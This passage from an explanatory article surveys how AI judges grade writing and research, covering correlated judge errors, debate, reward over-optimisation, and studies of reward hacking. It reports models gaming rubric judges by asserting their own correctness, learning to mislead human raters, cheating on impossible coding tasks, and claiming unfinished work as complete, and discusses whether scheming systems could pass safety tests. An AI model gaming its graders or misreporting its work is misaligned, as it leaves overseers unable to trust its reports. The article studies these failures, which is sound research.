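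Direct comparison also took less than half as long as grading with rubrics, and it worked better for all eight AI graders tested. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the rubrics often failed to register the differences between levels. GPT-5.4 gave the better outputs more points for their strengths but also deducted more for faults, which cancelled much of the gain. More ambitious essays might lose points in the same way, since a judge can find more to object to in them.

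The better outputs were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 pairs again after reversing which output was longer. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the preference for better outputs beyond the 50% expected by chance. If the same share applied to all the comparisons, removing it would lower the success rate from 67% to about 56%, only slightly above the rubrics' 54%. But longer legal work may be better because it covers more exceptions, and the rubric scores may depend on length too. The study is good evidence that these rubrics missed something, but weaker evidence that they missed insight.

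Adding insight as a rubric criterion doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the judge still has to recognise it. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reproduces part of an official essay rubric that runs from 1 to 6. An essay that scores 5 "effectively develops a point of view", while one that scores 6 does so both effectively and "insightfully".

### When several judges make the same mistakes

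Combining several judges helps when they make different mistakes. A majority vote of nine judges who are each right 70% of the time will be right about 90% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time if they all make the same errors.

Researchers summarise the overlap with an effective number of judges. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, then:

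$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten independent judges have a $\rho$ of 0 and count as ten. If $\rho$ is positive, the effective number of judges approaches $1/\rho$ as more are added, which limits how much adding similar judges can help.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges like them could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another set of sentences, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. Human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges across the three sets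 of questions, so people share errors too, but apparently less than the models do.

Earlier research had found that panels beat single judges. Kohli explains that this research compared panels with the average judge, which a panel can beat because individual judges' quirks cancel out. Picking the best judge after seeing the results slightly overstates that judge's performance, but chance is unlikely to explain a 6.5-point gap over 1,000 questions.

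Stronger judges can share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons. Each judge was right about 92% of the time, but together the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies made little difference to the correlation.

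Adding weaker judges gave more independent evidence but did not always improve decisions. A mixed group of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. On a second dataset, where the strong models were less accurate, the mixed group did better (71.3% against 68.0%). So a developer should test a panel on examples with trusted labels to see whether more judges help.

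Voting can't fix errors that every judge makes. In one experiment in *STRIVE* (2026), all eleven versions of the judge disagreed with people on the same 5 of 30 items.

### Judges of different designs

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests whether judges that work differently make different mistakes. It uses 5,003 judgements on individual criteria, with human labels from seven existing benchmarks, to compare three fast language models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which output only a probability for each permitted answer.

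On all seven sets of work that used graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The researchers then took Jev's 12 most confident wrong answers on each set, 84 in total. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%, compared with about half if their errors had been independent. They also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with the 47.9% expected if errors were independent.

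Combining the judges therefore helped little. No panel was clearly more accurate than its best member. The researchers also simulated a cascade, in which a decision model answers when it is confident and otherwise passes the work to a language model. With the fast language models, the cascade was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when they used the correct answers to set the confidence threshold. Cascades did save money, since the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

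Uncertain human labels may explain some of the apparent errors. Several people had rated the work in 72 of Jev's confident errors, and they disagreed with each other in 62 of them. The human raters may also have followed unwritten rules that the judges lacked. People gave 36% of essays by English learners one of the top two grades, while Jev and the three language models almost never did. But the language models also repeated Jev's answer in cases where every human rater agreed, so uncertain labels probably don't explain all the errors.

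Averaging still helps with errors that judges don't share, as it seems to have done for Philosophy bear's two models. But if every judge rates a familiar argument about buses as new, adding more judges will only make the wrong verdict look more certain.

### A critic can give the judge something to check

Another model can also help by pointing out a flaw that the judge can check. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read an AI model's critiques. Supporters of AI debate, in which two models argue in front of a judge, hope that exposing a false claim is usually easier than defending one.

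Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a program can check. A stronger model wrote an answer and defended it to a weaker judge. In the debate condition, a second copy of the stronger model independently decided whether the answer was right and argued for its view. The table shows how much debate improved the judge's score over hearing only the defence. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

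| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | -0.2 points |

One problem asked for a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given number $s$. With $n$ points, the smallest possible total is $2n - 1$, but the proposed program rejected a request only if $s$ was less than $n$. The judge on its own retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic gave the correct minimum and a case that the program would get wrong. With three points, the minimum is 5, but the program would allow a total of 3. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict.

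A judge can reject a correct objection if it doesn't check it. In another problem, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied that the program handled this case separately, which it didn't. When this judge was given only the defence, it did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts, compared with 31% when there was also a critic. Debate helped in the three pairings where the judge kept checking and the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

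Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. After reading only the critic's first message, the judges reached the same verdict as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, so a single critique is an alternative that needs less computation. The gains may be smaller in practice, because reading only one side can mislead a judge. In the pairing of the two larger Qwen models, the gain shrank when Elasky and colleagues used a simpler prompt. Five pairings are too few to establish when debate works.

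### Arguments that are too tangled to refute

A critic may know that a conclusion is false without being able to show why. Suppose a model defends a false conclusion with a hundred plausible steps, one of which is wrong. If the critic can't find that step, the judge will be weighing a detailed argument against a vague complaint. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Recchia and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how serious it is and whether it can be solved.

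Cooper and colleagues think clarity matters at least as much in philosophy as elsewhere, which is partly why their experts rate how clear each critique is. Marking down unclear arguments makes it harder to win by confusing the judge, but it can also penalise a sound argument that is unavoidably complicated.

Debate can also favour answers that are easy to defend. Recchia and colleagues give the example of guessing the next word in a document. A model may correctly identify the most likely word without being able to explain all the patterns behind its guess, so it could do better in a debate by choosing a less likely word with a simpler justification. Similarly, an experienced editor who senses that an essay is stale might lose a debate about it because they can't fully explain why.

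A critic can also mislead the judge by pointing out a real flaw. In trial debates on maths problems, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. A critic who rightly objected to one of these steps could lead the judge to reject a correct answer. Similarly, an essay can defend a true and important claim with one bad argument.

A critic would struggle to refute essay B because everything in it is true. The critic would have to argue that the essay tells readers nothing new, and a defender could reply by listing its correct statements. The critic might do better to find an earlier article that makes the same points. The judge could then compare the two texts instead of guessing what transport planners already know. Elasky and colleagues hope to extend their work to research proposals and other long texts, but so far they have tested debate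 only where a program could check the answer.

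## What happens when a model is trained to please the judge?

A judge can rank essays well and still badly overrate the one it scores highest. Suppose a developer has a model write 100 essays on free buses and keeps the one with the highest score. Assume each score is the essay's true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. This judge would put 75% of random pairs in the right order, roughly as well as the better judges of Reddit stories did.

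The scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41 (√2). The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 3.55 points above average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so each also accounts for half of that lead. The judge therefore overrates the winner by about 1.8 points, even though its errors average zero over all 100 essays.

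The winner is still a good essay, though a perfect judge would have found one 2.5 points above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If $Q$ is quality, $E$ is the error, both average zero and $s$ is the essay's score, then:

$$\text{expected quality} = s \times \frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(E)}$$

Under these assumptions, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Choosing from 10,000 drafts instead of 100 would raise the quality gain from 1.8 points to about 2.7. Real judges can do worse than this, because their errors don't always follow a bell curve and often aren't independent of what the model writes.

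### Rare, huge errors

An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the same judge also adds 20 points whenever an essay contains some odd feature, which appears in one draft in 1,000 regardless of quality. Among 100 drafts, the feature usually doesn't appear, and the expected quality gain falls only from 1.8 to 1.6. Among 10,000 drafts, about ten contain it, and one of those wins. The developer is in effect choosing the best of ten drafts, which gives a gain of only about 1.1, so generating more drafts has produced a worse essay. The problem would barely affect the judge's pairwise accuracy, since 99.8% of random pairs don't include the feature.

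Developers often limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two models give every text the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this limit can fail if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, because some models within the limit then earn arbitrarily high scores while their output is no better than at the start. The reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not have them.

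### Errors that a model can learn

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. A bias is a consistent preference for some feature, such as length or flattery, so a model can learn to score higher by producing more of that feature. It can't learn to exploit the noise, because noise is random.

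Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It will keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even beyond the lengths in the data, when the extra length no longer helps anyone. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

### The rise and fall of quality

To measure over-optimisation, Gao and colleagues needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised responses to score well with a small reward model and checked how the large one scored them.

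They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, a model writes $n$ responses and the small reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the model itself changes to make high-scoring responses more likely. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in the large model's score was close to:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

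The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it turns down. For best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the peak would be at a $d$ of 2. The KL divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so a $d$ of 2 corresponds to choosing from about 150 drafts. The whole gain would disappear at a $d$ of 4, or about 24 million drafts. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

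Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. Reward models of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

The same curve appears when developers train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve fits GPT-4's judgements of such models well. It also found that correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

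More preference data helps, but the gains grow slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the stand-in experiment with a reward model of 70 billion parameters. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 41%. The amount of safe optimisation also grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

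Both experiments used general requests rather than requests for essays or stories. They also treated a large reward model's scores as correct, so they show how far a small judge drifts from the large one but can't reveal the large one's mistakes.

### Training on a preference reward model

To train a model with a preference reward model, a developer has the model write several responses to each request and uses the reward model to score them. The training algorithm then makes the responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Any consistent difference in score can change the model being trained, even if the responses are equally good.

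*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a reward model's scores can differ between equally good answers. Asked to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, a model could correctly answer Novak Djokovic (men's singles) or Robert Farah (men's doubles). One popular reward model scored Djokovic at -1.3 and Farah at -19.3, slightly below the -18.8 it gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer. On a benchmark of questions with several right answers, this reward model scored right answers above wrong ones 99% of the time, but gave equally good answers similar scores only 42% of the time.

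The researchers then built a reward model with a deliberate flaw. In 80% of its training pairs, the preferred response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 20%, both responses were equally correct, but the preferred one used more hedging words. A model trained on this reward first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more. It answered a riddle with "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar", and later put "possibly" into most of its sentences.

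Treating similar scores as ties reduced the damage. With four existing reward models, this change raised results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and never lowered them by that much. But all the tests had checkable answers, and for writing the change could also do harm. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 was poor at choosing the best of four answers partly because it gave so many of them the same score.

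OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar problem in a public product. After the company launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. Investigators traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, this reward tended to score outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other outputs for the same problem.

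The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had applied the reward only to that personality, yet during training the mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the outputs that mentioned goblins also ended up in later training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so it had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the mentions.

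This evidence is unusually solid because anyone can count how often the word "goblin" appears. If a reward slightly favoured stale ideas that sound fresh, word counts wouldn't reveal the habit, and it could probably last much longer before anyone noticed.

The best evidence from human readers that preference reward models can improve writing comes from using them to select text rather than to train a model. Professional writers usually preferred the edits that Chakrabarty and colleagues' reward model selected, but choosing from 20 edits involves far less optimisation than a full training run.

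### Training on pairwise comparisons

A developer can also train on the judge's choices without turning them into scores. The model writes two stories for the same prompt, and the judge picks one. Training then makes the chosen story more likely and the rejected one less likely. The updated model writes new pairs, and the process repeats.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tested this on creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). They trained a large judge on the Reddit stories in LitBench, and it agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of new story pairs. They treated its choices as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and used the smaller judges to train story-writing models. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before choosing, and others answered immediately.

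The judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on the fixed set of human stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained with the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating. Further training raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the more accurate version produced a worse writer.

Quality rose and then fell here too. With one reasoning judge, the writer's rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the version at the peak would beat the later one in about 85% of comparisons. The largest writer trained with this judge peaked after about 130 steps, while a writer half its size peaked at about 320. Gao and colleagues had found no such effect of size, so the effect may depend on the method or the task.

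Highly rated writing could also be very repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the writer's best-rated stage opened with the same line. A judge that compares two stories for one prompt can't detect this because it never sees the stories for other prompts, but someone reading the whole collection would soon notice.

No people rated these stories. A different AI judge compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the ones from writers trained by the immediate judges 52.5% of the time, too close to half to confirm their advantage. The results show that a judge's accuracy on existing stories doesn't guarantee a good training signal, but they don't establish which kind of judge trains writers to produce stories that people would prefer.

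A prompted judge can give a yes-or-no reward instead. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) reports that training on such a reward, with an evaluation prompt refined against an adversarial model, generally worked better than training on a reward model. The share of responses rated excellent reached 92.4% to 96.6%. But because nearly all responses were rated excellent, this measure can't show whether the best ones improved.

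### Training on a rubric

With a rubric, the judge marks each criterion separately and the developer combines the marks into one reward. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes a version for open-ended writing in which the reward is the points earned divided by the points available, so 14 out of 20 gives 0.7. If the scoring fails, the reward is 0.4. This could be a small loophole, since a text that made the scoring fail would get a higher reward than one that scored 0.3.

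Rubrics do make judges harder to fool on a fixed set of examples. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) annotated 150 samples from the RubricBench collection that could mislead a judge, 50 through length, 50 through formatting and 50 through tone. They tested nine models with and without a rubric, and the table shows the average results.

| What could mislead the judge | Correct without a rubric | Correct with a rubric |
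|---|---|---|
| Length | 48% | 75% |
| Formatting | 42% | 70% |
| Tone | 51% | 78% |

Every model improved on all three kinds of sample. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved most, from 36% to 75% overall. With only 50 samples of each kind, any single model's score could be off by more than 10 points, but the improvement across all nine models is convincing. With a rubric, the judges still got about a quarter of the samples wrong, and nobody trained a model to exploit those errors.

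In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against rubrics, using questions about medicine and science. They checked the results with a panel of three stronger judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied were rejected by all three panel judges.

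With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of apparent progress that was false rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. Suppose a rubric for an essay on free buses includes "explains the effects on drivers and on pedestrians". In 36% of the false credits, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion, such as one that covered only drivers. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted something related but different, such as a general remark about traffic.

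A more serious problem remained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it compared them without one. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but lowered correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and 9% to things it should avoid. It's easy to list facts that belong in an answer, but impossible to list every way it could be wrong, vague or tedious. Essay B would do well on a rubric like this because it mentions benefits, drawbacks, different groups and local circumstances.

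Here too, all the measurements came from AI judges. On individual criteria, the panel of judges agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but that check didn't cover the panel's overall preferences. The panel might dislike long answers more than patients or doctors would.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a model can also get high scores from a rubric judge merely by claiming that its response is correct or meets the rubric. After 600 training steps in one run, all eight responses got full marks for 41.2% of the prompts, so the scores no longer distinguished between them. The researchers regraded suspicious responses with instructions to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text for every criterion about content.

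In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automated system repeatedly revised an AI agent and kept the changes that scored well. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly because the agent's wording came to match phrases the judge rewarded, but someone who saw only the score couldn't tell this from a real improvement.

### Training on a model's own judgements

In self-judging, a model compares or scores its own drafts and then learns from the verdicts, so it needs no new labels from people. In the most encouraging result for writing, professional annotators usually preferred Motwani and colleagues' self-trained story-writing model to the original model.

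It is less clear how long such gains can continue. Yu and colleagues found that repeated self-training raised a small model's average score on maths problems from 37.1 to 40.3 by the third round and a larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or lowered the scores. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite earlier work in which gains on a model's own rubric scores didn't necessarily carry over to scores from stronger judges.

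A model that judges its own writing can't discover a blind spot that affects both its writing and its judging. If it mistakes a standard argument about bus fares for a new one, it will reward itself for originality and make the argument more often. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that ordinary assistant training hardly increased a model's preference for predictable stories. That is mildly reassuring, but they didn't train any model on its own verdicts, which could cause such a preference to build up.

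### Wrong answers that convince people

The problem remains when a person replaces the AI judge. Gao and colleagues note that people sometimes choose an option that only appears to be what they want. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their own curves don't capture this failure because their experiments treat every label as correct.

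*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported a similar effect in text. Training on human approval made a model better at convincing people that its answers were right, but not better at the tasks, so people accepted more of its wrong answers.

This can happen without any intention to deceive. When a model can't answer a question correctly, it can win approval only by seeming right, so training rewards whatever makes its errors hard to spot. A model writing about free buses might learn to support a false claim with a precise passenger figure, because a reader with five minutes won't check it.

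More recent work has found cruder versions of this with AI judges, such as the responses that assert their own correctness. A developer can tell a judge to ignore those assertions. An invented passenger figure is harder to catch, because the judge would need to know the real one.

### Can developers contain the problem?

Developers can update the judge, stop training early or have experts check the results, so they don't have to train against one fixed judge until quality collapses.

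Updating the judge means collecting new labels on what the model writes now. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a developer covers the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds about $0.69\,\beta d$ to the final quality. The paper derives this result by assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, and doesn't test it. Even if the result holds, new judges would only delay the downturn. They wouldn't remove the ordinary overrating in the best-of-100 example, and new labels from people who make the same mistakes would teach the new judge those mistakes again.

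Revising a judge's instructions takes fewer resources but can fit the judge too closely to a few examples. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge tuned on ten cases until it matched those ten rather than human judgement in general.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) instead tunes rubrics on sections of academic papers written by human experts. Standard AI judges preferred model-written sections 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. With the tuned rubrics, the human-written sections scored higher, including on papers not used for tuning. This is promising, but rubrics tuned to favor human writing may partly reward signs of human authorship, which a model could learn to copy without improving the content.

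Stopping early works only if the developer can tell when quality has peaked. The training judge can't show this, because its scores usually keep rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the model's responses every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. If the gap between their scores widens, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. If one judge is just consistently stricter, the gap stays the same and doesn't cause a false alarm. But strong judges from different companies share many of their errors, and the gap wouldn't widen if the model exploited a shared error.

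Mahmoud and colleagues found a measure of progress on the rubric that doesn't need a second judge. They showed the model the rubric and had it write answers, then compared the probability it gave those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities get closer as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In all four of their main runs, the measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score, and its correlation with that score was at least 0.91. However, because it tracks only performance on the rubric, developers can't use it to detect faults that the rubric leaves out.

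A limit on KL divergence from the starting model is easier to apply, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't produce better responses at the same divergence.

Expert checks are the most direct safeguard, but they are also the least tested. Neither Motwani and colleagues nor Chakrabarty and colleagues had people rate the writing at several points in a long training run, which would show whether its quality had peaked. The judge trained on expert ratings of philosophical arguments hasn't been tested this way either, because its published study didn't include using the judge's scores to train a model.

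A large lab could afford such a test. Distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split takes about 400 comparisons, or about 67 hours of expert time at ten minutes per comparison. For essays on free buses, transport planners could compare drafts from the start, middle and end of training without knowing which was which, and record whether they learned anything from each.

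## Can AI judges be trusted with research, including research on AI safety?

Academics spend a lot of time reviewing one another's papers. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) suggests that AI reviewers could free up resources worth perhaps $1.5 billion a year in the United States alone. But a reviewer has to both find errors and judge whether a paper matters, and an AI model may be much better at one than the other. Researchers can check a reported error against their data, so a few false alarms would do little harm, but they can't check a judgment of their paper's importance in the same way.

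Zhang and Abernethy (2025), as summarised by Reinstein and colleagues, propose using language models to look for critical problems in papers instead of writing full reviews. They tested this on withdrawn papers and found that top reasoning models did best, but they still recommend human oversight. They also used an AI judge to score the results, and it might have missed some of the same errors as the models it was scoring.

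Other researchers have compared AI reviews with a paper's later success. Reinstein and colleagues describe a study in which Pataranutaporn and others asked four models to rate 1,220 economics papers from 110 journals. The ratings generally matched the journals' rankings. This tests whether models can detect large differences in quality, since papers from 110 journals probably vary widely. The researchers also changed or removed the authors' names and institutions on 330 papers, and found that the models favoured elite institutions, and prominent men over equally prominent women.

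A bias like this can make a judge look more accurate. In another study that Reinstein and colleagues cite, AI agents compared papers in pairs and identified highly cited ones better than the usual rating methods did, but they seemed to favour established institutions. If papers from famous universities get more citations regardless of their quality, favouring those universities will improve a judge's citation predictions while making its assessments of quality less accurate.

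The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research and publishes their reviews, which offer a better standard for comparison. Reinstein and colleagues planned to have GPT-5 Pro review 59 papers that these experts had already evaluated, using the same criteria. The model would rate each paper's evidence, methods, clarity, openness, relevance to global priorities and overall quality, with an uncertainty range for each. Separate ratings could show that a model's ratings match the experts' on a paper's methods but not on its relevance.

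The experts' reviews were already public, so the model might have seen them in training. Reinstein and colleagues therefore planned a second round using papers whose evaluations hadn't come out yet. A larger sample would also help, because with 59 papers, a measured correlation of 0.5 would be consistent with a true correlation from about 0.28 to 0.67.

### When an AI agent does the research

An AI agent is a model that can run programs and work through a task over many steps. An agent that does research has to judge its own work as it goes, such as whether a result is real and what to try next. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents questions from unpublished machine learning research. The agents did all the engineering, but the unpublished research's original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't show how often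 this happens, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach.

AI models seem to be improving quickly on tasks with a clear target. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, describes a study of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics replied that Anthropic had removed a lot of data from the public version of the study, and that its spending on computing power had grown even faster. Even if METR is right, its estimate covers only tasks where someone has already decided what counts as success, so we learn little from it about whether models can choose a question worth asking.

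### Work that looks better than it is

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks AI models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing good work, especially when the work is hard to check. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he bases this on his own experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and he didn't measure how often the models' work looks better than it is.

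For example, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", the tendency of a model that has learned "A is B" to fail to conclude that B is A. The model often skipped substantial parts of the project without mentioning this in its report. It tended to skip the harder parts, particularly those that a program couldn't easily check. When Greenblatt asked a model directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually answered at once that it hadn't.

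Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but mostly in straightforward cases. When the first model wrote the reviewer's instructions, the review was sometimes much less critical. Reviewers occasionally missed cheating even when told what kind to look for, and were much more likely to miss it when not told. They also often accepted poor excuses, such as a claim that an unfinished part was "future work".

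Greenblatt found that a reviewer's rating could have surprisingly little to do with how much a model had achieved, partly because attempts involving cheating often achieved less but looked better. Suppose ten agents each analyse a trial of free buses. Eight complete 70% of the analysis and say so, while two complete half of it, invent the rest and claim to have finished. A reviewer that believes the reports will choose one of the two worst analyses.

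Greenblatt may have seen these problems more often than most users because he gives models long, difficult tasks, often lets them work unsupervised, and tends to ask for things that are hard to check. He also can't always tell whether a model is unable to do something or is giving a misleading account of what it did. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it reached the limit on how much text it could process. It may have learned to finish before running out of space, but that wouldn't explain why its reports left out the unfinished parts. Greenblatt suspects that developers' training methods reward work that looks complete when the grader can't easily check it.

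Developers have measured similar behaviour by giving models impossible coding tasks. In tests cited in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Most real tasks are possible, so these figures don't show how often either model misleads ordinary users.

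### How honest research could produce a false assurance of safety

Some researchers hope to use AI agents to make much more powerful AI systems safe. People would first check that an agent isn't scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden goal. That agent would help with research on whether its successor is safe, the successor would help assess the next system, and people would gradually hand over more of the work. Each step would produce an estimate of the chance that the next system is scheming.

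Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this plan could fail even if none of the research agents is scheming. The agents could make honest mistakes that neither they nor the people checking them notice. Everyone might then feel confident that a dangerous system is safe.

Much of the argument depends on how easily people can check the work. People are good at judging some tasks even without clear criteria. For example, most people can tell whether a photo contains a bus, even if they can't say what makes something look like one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks that have no clear criteria and also tend to mislead human judges. On such tasks, a person's approval doesn't show that the work is correct, so training an agent to win approval may not make it more accurate.

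One such task is judging what safety tests imply about a powerful AI system. Researchers can't safely put the system in a position to do serious harm to see what happens, but they can test its honesty in artificial situations, examine its internal workings or try their methods on weaker models. A system that tells the truth in 1,000 test conversations may be honest, or it may have recognised the tests.

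An AI researcher could accidentally make this problem worse. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the purpose of the test to the system being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

### Ten reassuring papers

Even if every paper states its own uncertainty correctly, people can still make mistakes when they combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same assumption, they provide much less reassurance than ten independent papers would.

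Suppose that, before anyone tests the system, there is a 50% chance that it is scheming. Each of the ten papers reports one test, which a safe system would certainly pass. A scheming system would have a 50% chance of passing each test, unless an assumption behind all ten tests is wrong, in which case it would pass them all. If there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong, a scheming system has a 55% chance overall of passing any one test (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1).

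Now suppose the system passes all ten tests. Someone who treats them as independent would calculate the chance that it is scheming as:

$$\frac{0.55^{10}}{1 + 0.55^{10}} \approx 0.25\%$$

The correct calculation takes the shared assumption into account:

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10}}{1 + 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10}} \approx 9.2\%$$

The real risk is about 36 times the estimate, although each paper gave the right odds for its own test. Another 90 papers based on the same assumption would lower the risk only to 9.1%. A single test that didn't depend on that assumption could be more informative than all 90 papers.

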